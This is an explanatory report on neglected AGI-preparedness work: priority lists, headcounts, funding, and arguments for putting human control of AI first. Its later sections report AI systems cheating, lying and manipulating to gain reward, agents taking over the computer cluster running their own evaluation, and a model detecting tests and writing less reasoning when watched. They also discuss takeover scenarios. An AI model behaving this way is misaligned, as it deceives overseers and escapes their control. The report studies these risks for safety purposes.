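# Neglected work in preparing for AGI: what is most needed before transformative AI arrives

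## What AGI preparedness means and what makes a topic neglected

AGI preparedness is work done before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives so that societies can handle its consequences. Part of it is technical research on keeping AI systems under human control. The rest is a mix of law, institutional design, ethics, diplomacy and forecasting, and much of it belongs to no established discipline. Few people do any of this work full time, and those who do disagree about which preparations are most needed and which get too little effort.

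### The basic terms

AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A chess program that beats every human is not AGI, because it is useless for anything else. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that did only chemistry might transform society without being general. AGI might also not be transformative. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, allows that AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt.

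Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system to be more capable than a large organisation of humans. Such a system might not need deeper insights than people have. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd asks readers to imagine the most capable person they know thinking sixty times faster, making copies of themselves at will and sharing whatever one copy learns with all the others.

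An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which by implication could design a better one again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It happens through a loop in which AI systems take over a growing share of the research, which amounts to a larger research workforce. That workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it further.

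Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, which works against the loop. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If *r* is above 1, the research workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is below 1, progress slows. They cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Other obstacles might well slow it, though. For instance, experiments need computing power, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether a shortage of it would stall the loop as mixed.

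Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is hard because developers train a system by adjusting trillions of numerical parameters until outputs that look good become more likely, rather than by writing goals into it. Todd explains that they can therefore reward behaviour but not directly reward motives. An AI that always tells the truth and one that does so only when a lie might be caught can earn the same reward in training.

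### Why preparedness came to mean more than alignment

The definition of alignment does not specify who the designers are or what they intend. Todd argues that several dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely. A dictator today needs the loyalty of many soldiers, but one person could command an army of obedient machines, so success in alignment may even increase the danger of dictatorship. Economic and military competition could push aside human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. And if some AI systems have experiences, people would still need to work out how they ought to treat them, however obedient the systems were.

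Karnofsky (2022) illustrates the same separation more starkly with a thought experiment. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, he asked what a realistic best case for the arrival of transformative AI would look like. In an appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, he assumed extraordinary luck, in which alignment turns out to be straightforward and cheap and the people at every leading AI company sincerely want what is best for the world. Even so, he found it daunting to picture the steps from there to a good outcome. The open questions include who may create digital people and whether those people vote, whether aligned AI should be an ordinary commercial service, and whether the world needs some kind of global governance to stop countries racing each other to settle the galaxy.

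The exercise removes the alignment problem, and many hard questions remain. That alone does not mean people should work on them now, because aligned AI might answer them better than people can. Karnofsky thought it unwise to count on that.

### From research questions to a research group

Karnofsky's list, published in February 2022 while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to define the work. He thought that people who wanted transformative AI to go well were held back more by unanswered questions than by a lack of money. If alignment is very hard, funders should pay for persuasion and for coordination between developers. If it is fairly easy, they might do better to help the most responsible developers get ahead. Because nobody knew how hard it was, funders could not spend large sums with confidence. He sorted the open questions under alignment, AI strategy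 and "takeoff dynamics" (how abruptly AI's effects will arrive), and estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people to work on them full time.

Karnofsky called one entry the AI deployment problem. Suppose a company is 95% sure that three more months of scaling would give it a "virtual scientist" able to automate technological progress. It would need at least another year to be confident of aligning the system, and it has no idea how close its rivals are. It has to decide whether to build, wait, approach its rivals or go to its government. Karnofsky knew of no plausible general proposal for such a company. When he worked through similar scenarios, he noticed that protecting a trained system from theft mattered in a broad range of them.

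Alignment still takes up a good part of Karnofsky's list. Lukas Finnveden left it out on purpose. In an earlier memo on neglected topics he had discussed how important, tractable and neglected such issues were, along with the objection that people could leave them to future AI systems. Then, in January 2024, came a series of project lists. Finnveden (2024), in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, sorted the projects into five groups:

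- Governance during explosive technological growth. Governments barely keep up with technology now, and Finnveden considers what happens if it moves thirty or more times faster. A favourite project is to draft norms for how states and AI companies should act when an intelligence explosion looks possible.
- Epistemics, meaning people's ability to reach correct and well-considered beliefs. Projects include an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful AI persuasion.
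- Sentience and rights of digital minds, that is, of AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Here Finnveden wanted someone to take existing proposals for AI companies and add enough detail to make them easy to carry out.
- Backup plans for misaligned AI. If developers fail to align their systems and those systems gain power anyway, some dispositions would be less bad than others, and developers might be able to nudge systems towards them.
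- Cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems, and people who rely on them, better at bargaining and at avoiding conflict.

Finnveden chose projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came within about ten years, and that were not mainly about aligning or controlling AI (or about engineered pandemics). Most would still be valuable if aligned AI were guaranteed. The backup plans are the exception, since they matter precisely when alignment has failed. The series therefore covers nearly everything useful that someone could do other than trying to make alignment succeed.

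Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) is the same series on the website of a group that has since specialized in this area. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024, building on the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. They call their subject AI macrostrategy, meaning research on which large-scale choices most affect the long-run future. Their launch coincided with the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and their agenda included new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies, the rights of digital beings, and how to achieve a very good future rather than one that merely avoids catastrophe. The founders wrote that they tended to think many areas outside alignment were "particularly neglected".

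### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

"Neglected" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) first devised a way of comparing problems by three factors, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a quantitative form. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that Todd and MacAskill co-founded, so its question is a practical one: how much good would one more person do by working on this problem? That is hard to estimate in one go, so the framework splits it up:

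> good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first factor is importance, which is how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours estimates as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness. If *n* people already work on a problem, one more raises the total by a fraction 1/*n*, so neglectedness is 1/*n*.

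The formula always holds algebraically because the intermediate terms cancel. People add a substantive assumption when they treat tractability as unrelated to the size of the field, so that doubling the field from 30 people to 60 achieves as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. This assumes logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the assumption for areas that contain many dissimilar problems. People tend to take the best and easiest opportunities first, and if the effort required ranges over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort produces roughly the same progress. Drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, having followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources going into them grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the drug figures may have other causes, and offers the "law" only as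 a good first approximation.

Suppose the total value of the work in a field of *n* people is *k* ln *n*, where *k* combines importance and tractability. One more person then adds about *k*/*n*, the derivative. That is *k*/30 in a field of 30 people and *k*/1,000 in an equally important and tractable field of 1,000, so a newcomer to the smaller field does about 33 times as much good as a newcomer to the larger one. These sizes roughly match Todd's estimates of around 1,000 people researching alignment and control and tens working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power.

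The advantage shrinks as more people join the small field. If 30 people joined at the same time, they would do about 23 times as much good in the small field as in the large one. Once the small field had grown to 300 people, the next person would do only about three times as much good there as in the large one.

The small field's advantage is also easily cancelled by lower tractability. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the large field's problem but only 0.3% of the small field's, the two newcomers do equal good. The number of people in a field can be counted, at least roughly, but tractability has to be estimated, and 80,000 Hours calls it typically the hardest of the three factors to score. The least certain number in the calculation can therefore cancel the effect of the most certain one. A person's own abilities can also cancel it, since 80,000 Hours reckons that the top performers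 in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

The curve may have a different shape in young fields, and most preparedness topics are young. Cotton-Barratt notes that his law breaks down at the start of a field, when returns may be higher. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that output in new fields grew more like the square root of the number of contributors. If both fields in the example followed a square-root curve, the newcomer's advantage would drop from a factor of 33 to about 6.

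### Why a small field may be small

According to 80,000 Hours, ageing accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, but only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. A field can therefore be small because people considered the problem and decided not to work on it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extreme case. If all donors shared the same values and the same good information, they would move money to whatever did the most good at the margin, until every cause with any funding did equally well there. Neglectedness would then not predict which funded causes did more good at the margin, and the causes with no funding would be the worst ones.

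Real donors are far less well informed than that, but they don't choose at random either. The essay recommends looking for topics that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, above all because they care less about the beneficiaries. This can be hard to apply to a topic like digital minds. People may neglect it because AI systems have no votes or money, which is a bad reason, or because nobody has a good theory of how consciousness arises even in humans, which may be a good reason for a researcher to choose something else. Counting the people who work on the topic doesn't show which reason explains the neglect.

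A topic can look neglected because the relevant work is going on under another name. Most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research, which 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. It leaves such effort out of the headcount and lowers the tractability score instead, because neighbouring fields will already have tried many of the promising approaches. In his appendix, Karnofsky guessed that, although many academics study ethics, fewer than ten were doing so in a way likely to inform how people should weigh the possible outcomes of transformative AI. The field could be counted as those few specialists or as the thousands of academics who study ethics. The same ambiguity affects any topic that constitutional lawyers, arms-control experts or labour economists have studied for decades. How narrowly a problem is defined also matters. A narrow problem with a good solution,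 such as malaria, will look more pressing than global health as a whole, and an advocate can make almost any topic look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. Estimating importance for the same narrow problem is a check against this.

There is some work that nobody can usefully do yet. Karnofsky wanted experiments that would reveal how hard alignment is, but recognised that some might have to wait for more capable models. He also expected the strategic situation to become clearer as transformative AI drew nearer. People may take up such work without prompting once it becomes possible, which is why 80,000 Hours suggests looking at where resources are heading as well as where they are today. Waiting makes sense only if the work, once possible, can be finished before someone needs the result.

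By late 2026 that interval looked short. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that at Anthropic the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, misrepresent their work and fail at debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion. But they also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. They argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary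 policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence came in.

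## Which areas appear on priority lists and how many people work on them

To judge whether preparedness is neglected, we need a list of the problems and a count of the people working on them. Researchers have published several lists but fewer counts, and most counts group people by organisation rather than by problem. For many areas on the lists, the best figure is one author's impression of how many people work there.

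### What the lists contain

Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), looked for measures that help, or at least do no harm, on many different views about AI. He wanted to avoid plans that rest on contested positions, such as an indefinite pause or a race to beat China. Among the measures that passed, he asked which were most neglected relative to how much good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He ended up with eleven priorities:

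1. Speed up research on alignment and control before AI itself accelerates. Control here means catching and blocking bad behaviour in systems that may be misaligned.
2. Make it clear what AI can already do, through outside testing, reporting rules and whistleblower protection, so that no company can start an intelligence explosion in secret.
3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses. If an AI system escaped onto the internet today, nobody could track all the computing power it was using or turn that power off quickly, although engineers could design chips that allow it.
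4. Prepare for an international slowdown. Todd thinks that even one extra year, if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development, could reduce the risks significantly at a small cost.
5. Maintain a balance of power between people, companies and countries, while working towards a treaty that shares the benefits of AI in return for restraint.
6. Secure the AI companies against theft of their models. Todd doubts that they could keep out a determined state, but better security would reduce the number of thieves who could succeed and slow down the rest.
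7. Prevent the worst engineered pandemics with wastewater monitoring, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and fast vaccines.
8. Prepare for the questions that remain after AGI, including digital minds, the governance of space, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them without anyone seizing power.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this, which includes securing computing power and money that people could deploy at very short notice.
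10. Tell the public what is happening and train more people. Todd sees a particular shortage of government staff who understand the technology.
11. Improve the list, since nobody can be confident that what they are doing is best.

Todd estimates that "just tens of people" worldwide work on the questions in item 8, but he does not rank areas by neglect alone. He says the first priority is to get through the transition without losing control of AI, letting a narrow group take power, or suffering a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. He also includes in item 8 several topics that other authors treat separately.

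The other lists have narrower purposes. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) describes eight projects that someone could set up, several as new organisations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026 on managing the automation of AI research, most of them for the US government. IFP included only measures that would have some benefit even if that automation never happens, a condition that would be hard to meet for a topic like digital minds. Finnveden deliberately left out alignment and pandemics. An area's absence from a list may therefore be weak evidence of how important the author thinks it is.

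### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, is the most detailed count of people working on AI safety. He listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated each one's full-time equivalent staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. For September 2025 he estimated 604 full-time equivalents at 67 technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. For 2022 he estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

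Taken literally, the estimates imply that technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold. Some of that growth appears only because McAleese included more organisations the second time. Another problem makes growth look slower than it was. One reader noticed that McAleese's 2022 analysis had put the technical field of 2016 below 50 people, whereas the new one put it above 100. Part of the difference arises because the new model simplifies by giving each organisation its present size from the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. Google Scholar profiles separately suggest rapid growth in governance, as 45 researchers had tagged theirs "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 had by 2025.

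McAleese counts people at AI safety organisations, so he misses academics who do safety research without using the label and company staff who do it part of the time. Some of his figures for individual organisations are too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese listed 10. He listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about governing transformative AI.

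80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control, but no method for it. McAleese's figure is 600, but the reader who noticed the upward revisions suggested that, if the pattern held, McAleese was still undercounting by 50–100%. That would mean 900 to 1,200 people, a range that includes 80,000 Hours' figure. Todd puts the total working full time on his priorities "in the thousands", compared with more than 100,000 working to speed AI up.

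For most other AI risks, 80,000 Hours says only that the number of people working on them is in the tens. Its *Extreme power concentration* mentions a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who are trying to prevent AI from concentrating power, with even fewer doing so full time. This counts only people the organisation knows about. IFP estimates that "barely 50 people" worldwide work on technical AI verification, meaning ways to check how someone else is using their AI chips, and calls even this optimistic. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, about 26 times IFP's estimate, asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research. Verification is one of the main tools they would need.

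The only staffing figure for space governance covers a single project. Forethought has three full-time scholars on a six-month fellowship, and one or two more full-time equivalents support them.

McAleese sorted organisations by the kind of work they do, so his data can fill few of the remaining gaps. His non-technical categories include research, governance and advocacy, but not digital minds, space or the redesign of institutions. His data can, however, be used to check a conclusion in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, for which Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations on commission from Rethink Priorities. Dickens concluded that advocacy aimed at getting policies adopted is neglected, since research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it. The organisations that McAleese files under advocacy have 79 full-time equivalents, about one in six of his non-technical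 total. Governance organisations do some advocacy too, so the true share is probably higher.

### Counting papers

Publication counts don't depend on which organisations someone thought to include. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The researchers also searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders in the affiliations and acknowledgements.

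The model classed nine papers from 2019 as safety papers, or 0.3% of those accepted. There were 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 figure was already 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before NeurIPS took place. The boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, so the exact percentages depend on the instructions the researchers gave the model. But those instructions are unlikely to explain a rise of this size, because the same model applied the same rules to every year.

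The growth came mostly from outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable texts did, or about 16%. The researchers call this a lower bound because they searched for a fixed list of organisations and could have missed a credit in an appendix. Even so, several hundred safety papers a year probably come from people who don't appear in McAleese's spreadsheet. Few of them are likely to work on safety full time, but their work is a good reason to treat his figure of 600 as a minimum.

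The papers are also concentrated in a few topics. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness 298 and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 286. These four topics make up 73% of the total. Far fewer papers cover control (nine), "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so as to study them (five), biological risk (three) and AI welfare (two).

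The low counts for AI welfare (two papers) and policy (26) are very weak evidence of neglect, because a philosopher who writes about the moral status of AI would normally publish in a philosophy journal, and a lawyer wouldn't send an article on emergency powers to ICML. The low count for control is better evidence, because control is an engineering subject that these conferences could publish. McAleese also found few people working on control, with 11 full-time equivalents at organisations he categorised under it. However, he gave each organisation only one category, and a lot of safety research appears as preprints or blog posts, so the gap is probably smaller than either figure suggests.

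### Where the money goes

Funding has grown faster than any of the headcounts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field). The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 by the time of the announcement. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of just over $1 billion for all its causes in 2025, so its AI safety funding alone may soon reach that amount.

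Other funders are smaller, but several are growing quickly. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and Macroscopic Ventures is on course to more than triple its giving in 2026. The bulletin's totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) covers 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants. About 86% of the roughly $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Founders Pledge granted just over $1 million in six months, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

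Conference papers also show that one funder is far ahead of the rest. Coefficient Giving appears under its old name in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in ten. An area that doesn't interest Coefficient Giving will therefore have trouble raising money elsewhere.

None of these totals is broken down by preparedness area. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round for power concentration, worth $4 million, though it says more money is available privately. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) planned a 2026 budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million for about 13 to 16 staff, who cover several areas between them. The amount Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August would fund Forethought's higher budget for 69 years. There seem to be no public totals for digital minds, space governance, epistemic tools, the redesign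 of institutions or preparation for a slowdown. Adding up individual grants from funders' databases would miss some, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all of its grants.

80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics, and that spending from all sources on preventing the worst-case ones is probably under $10 billion. It calls biosecurity neglected compared with climate change, which attracts about $1.6 trillion. That may be right, but the philanthropic money alone is 250 times the size of the one public grant round for power concentration. "Neglected" can mean either that an area has too little money for its importance or that it has hardly any.

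If Coefficient Giving's forecast is right, its AI commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years. In McAleese's models, technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%. The comparison is rough because commitments can cover several years and his count is now a year old. Still, it suggests that the field is increasingly short of people and worked-out projects. Karnofsky held a similar view in 2022, when there was much less money.

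### The lists and the counts side by side

The table below shows how fully each list covers nine areas. "Yes" means the area has its own item or recommendation, and "partly" means it comes up within another one. Finnveden's column is based on his five project groups, so an area marked "no" may still have an individual project in the series. Numbers in brackets refer to Todd's priorities and IFP's recommendations.

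| Area | Finnveden 2024 | Forethought 2026 | Todd 2026 | IFP 2026 | Best headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Partly (backup plans if alignment fails) | Partly | Yes (1) | Partly (6) | About 600 (McAleese) to 1,000 (80,000 Hours) |
| Slowing down and verification | No | Partly | Yes (4) | Yes (6–12, 22–23) | About 50 on technical verification (IFP) |
| Power concentration | No | Yes | Yes (5) | Partly (2) | A few dozen (80,000 Hours) |
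| Redesigning institutions | Partly | Partly | Partly (8) | No | None |
| Digital minds | Yes | Partly | Yes (8) | No | Within the "tens" for item 8 (Todd) |
| Space governance | No | Yes | Yes (8) | No | 4 to 5 at one organisation (Forethought) |
| Epistemic tools | Yes | Yes | Partly (9) | No | None |
| Biosecurity | No (left out on purpose) | No | Yes (7) | Yes (14) | None |
| State capacity | No | No | Partly (10) | Yes (3–5) | About 135 at three public bodies (McAleese) |

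The figure for state capacity combines McAleese's estimates for the UK's AI Security Institute (75), the European AI Office (50) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). IFP wants Congress to give the US center enough funding for a staff of 184.

No area has a "yes" in every column. Institutional redesign fares worst because it isn't a separate item on any list and has no headcount. It may be the most neglected area in the table, or it may be too vague for anyone to turn it into a project or count the people working on it.

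Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Todd, Finnveden and Forethought belong to the same small circle. If they all overlook an area, it will be missing from three of the four columns.

### Whether established professions already cover the work

Most of the low counts include only people who think of their work as being about advanced AI. Antitrust lawyers work on companies that grow too powerful, scholars of democracy study how governments slide into dictatorship, and labour economists study what happens to wages when machines replace workers. If these people count, power concentration may not be neglected. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society work on power concentration in general, but says very few of them focus on the extreme form that AI could make possible.

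80,000 Hours' own illustrative scenario is a good test of that reply. In it, a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029 and gains three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all AI development in the United States. Apex then proposes to merge with a rival, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power for training and running American AI systems. This is an ordinary antitrust problem, and a lawyer who knew nothing about AGI could explain why someone should block the merger. The president proposes to block it, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that doing so would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. People who ask their AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments for it from systems that one of the two companies built.

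Antitrust law covers the merger, but the president is defeated because officials and citizens rely on advice from AI systems with a hidden bias towards the company that made them. Catching that bias would require auditing AI models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group, and antitrust lawyers don't have the skills for it. Similarly, labour economists can estimate how far automation would push down wages, but that doesn't address another of 80,000 Hours' worries, that governments might stop serving their citizens once AI companies paid most of the taxes.

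The professions cover some of the work, so the field is less neglected than its headcount of 30 suggests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2,000 lawyers and scholars each spend a tenth of their time on work that would also help against an AI-enabled seizure of power. That would add the equivalent of 200 people, bringing the field to 230. The advantage of joining it rather than alignment, a field of 1,000, would fall from 33-fold to a little over fourfold. However, alignment needs the same correction, since most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated organisations. If outsiders doubled its effective size to 2,000, the advantage would be nearly ninefold. Nobody knows the right numbers, but claims of neglect should probably use a factor closer to ten or less, rather than 33.

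The correction also varies by area. Lawyers already work on space, and Forethought puts the space industry's lobbying at tens of millions of dollars a year, so the area mainly lacks analysis independent of the companies. Verification can draw on nuclear arms control, where Project Vela, run by an American defence research agency, developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban treaty. That experience helps in designing agreements, but engineers still have to build and test devices that can detect what a data centre's chips are doing, and IFP says that none of the methods is mature.

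80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Badly executed efforts could backfire, for instance by giving ideas to people who want power. If lawyers, officials and engineers follow that advice in their current jobs, people who aren't counted as specialists will do much of the useful work.

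## The case for putting human control of AI first

Alignment and control already employ more people than any other area on the lists, and many researchers think they should still come first. If AI systems take control of the world from people, nobody will be able to carry out plans for digital minds or space law, however good those plans are.

This argument needs another premise, as a simple model shows. Let *c* be the probability that people keep control, and *g* the value of the future if they do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a future without human control is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is *c* × *g*. With *c* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.8, raising *c* by 0.1 adds 0.08, while raising *g* by 0.1 adds only 0.05. But if people would use their control poorly, so that *g* is 0.3, raising *c* by 0.1 adds only 0.03, while raising *g* by 0.1 still adds 0.05. The value of each kind of work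 therefore depends on how well the other goes. Putting control first makes sense only if the future would go fairly well once control was secure, if *c* is easier to raise than *g*, or if control is urgent and the other problems can wait. The last of these is probably the strongest reason, and it depends on how soon people might lose control.

### Christiano's evidence

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique behind ChatGPT, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself.

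He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did.

If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at around 50%. He expects the real figure to be lower because developers will take some precautions, but still exceptionally high. He admits that no model or record of similar events supports any particular number. In the shorter term, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and says the risk of losing control in that year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh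 Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Part of his evidence is how current systems behave. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. However, the agents did not come to treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over everything.

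That is a large gap, and people who reject his conclusion will mostly say that future systems won't cross it. Zvi, who largely agrees with Christiano, lists several ways things could turn out better. A system might stop seeking control once it had its reward, or because going further seemed too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. The incident is good evidence that agents will seize computers in pursuit of a score, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable agent would do next.

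The rest of the evidence is about the speed of AI progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's view that AI produced more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but AI companies are trying hard to automate it. He also cites data from Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months.

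The usual safety checks are getting less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which recognised about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test might mean only that the model had recognised the test. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it also wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

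Christiano's proposed remedies include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. Security is essential to this. If a company pauses because its newest model is dangerous, and someone then steals the model, the company faces an equally advanced rival that is likely to be less careful, and pausing any longer would let that rival pull ahead.

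Christiano doesn't expect research to make all this unnecessary. His centre is developing a theoretical backup in case present alignment methods fail completely. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

### The view that nobody should build superintelligence yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied the risks of superintelligence for over two decades, takes the stronger position that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, however carefully. Because training rewards behaviour rather than motives, developers could give a system the wrong goals without noticing. With a weaker system they can discover the mistake and retrain, but a superintelligence could prevent them from doing so. In May 2026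 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about whether chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and a US–China agreement could provide more time.

MIRI's researchers have drafted such an agreement. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until someone could develop it safely. They prefer this to a race, though they accept that the United States might lose some of its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

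Others are less sure that present methods will fail. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects superintelligence within two to three years. He told Reed (2026) that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He also thinks that fewer than ten leaders could together slow frontier development.

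Christiano, Irving and MIRI disagree about how likely disaster is, but all three positions give reasons to want a way to stop AI development. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls creating one "building the brakes" and argues that the case for it is quite strong. It expresses much less confidence that countries could use the brakes together. Alignment research alone won't produce the brakes, so people in this camp call several other kinds of work neglected.

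### Verification, thresholds and shutdown

If the United States and China agreed to stop training new models, each would want to know that the other wasn't secretly using its chips to continue. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware lab that builds prototype verification tools. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports his view that if the two countries made such a deal next month, their only option would be to shut down their data centres entirely. They would lose everything else those chips do, so they would be much less likely to agree.

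Amodo's pilot aims to let existing models keep running. The cluster reports which model it is using. A separate server reruns the cluster's work with that model and compares the results, then checks that the model accounts for all the traffic on the cluster's network. Unexplained traffic might be a sign of hidden training. Because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input, the server has to distinguish harmless variation from cheating. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic has a prototype running on its live service that checks that the outputs come from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that training produces.

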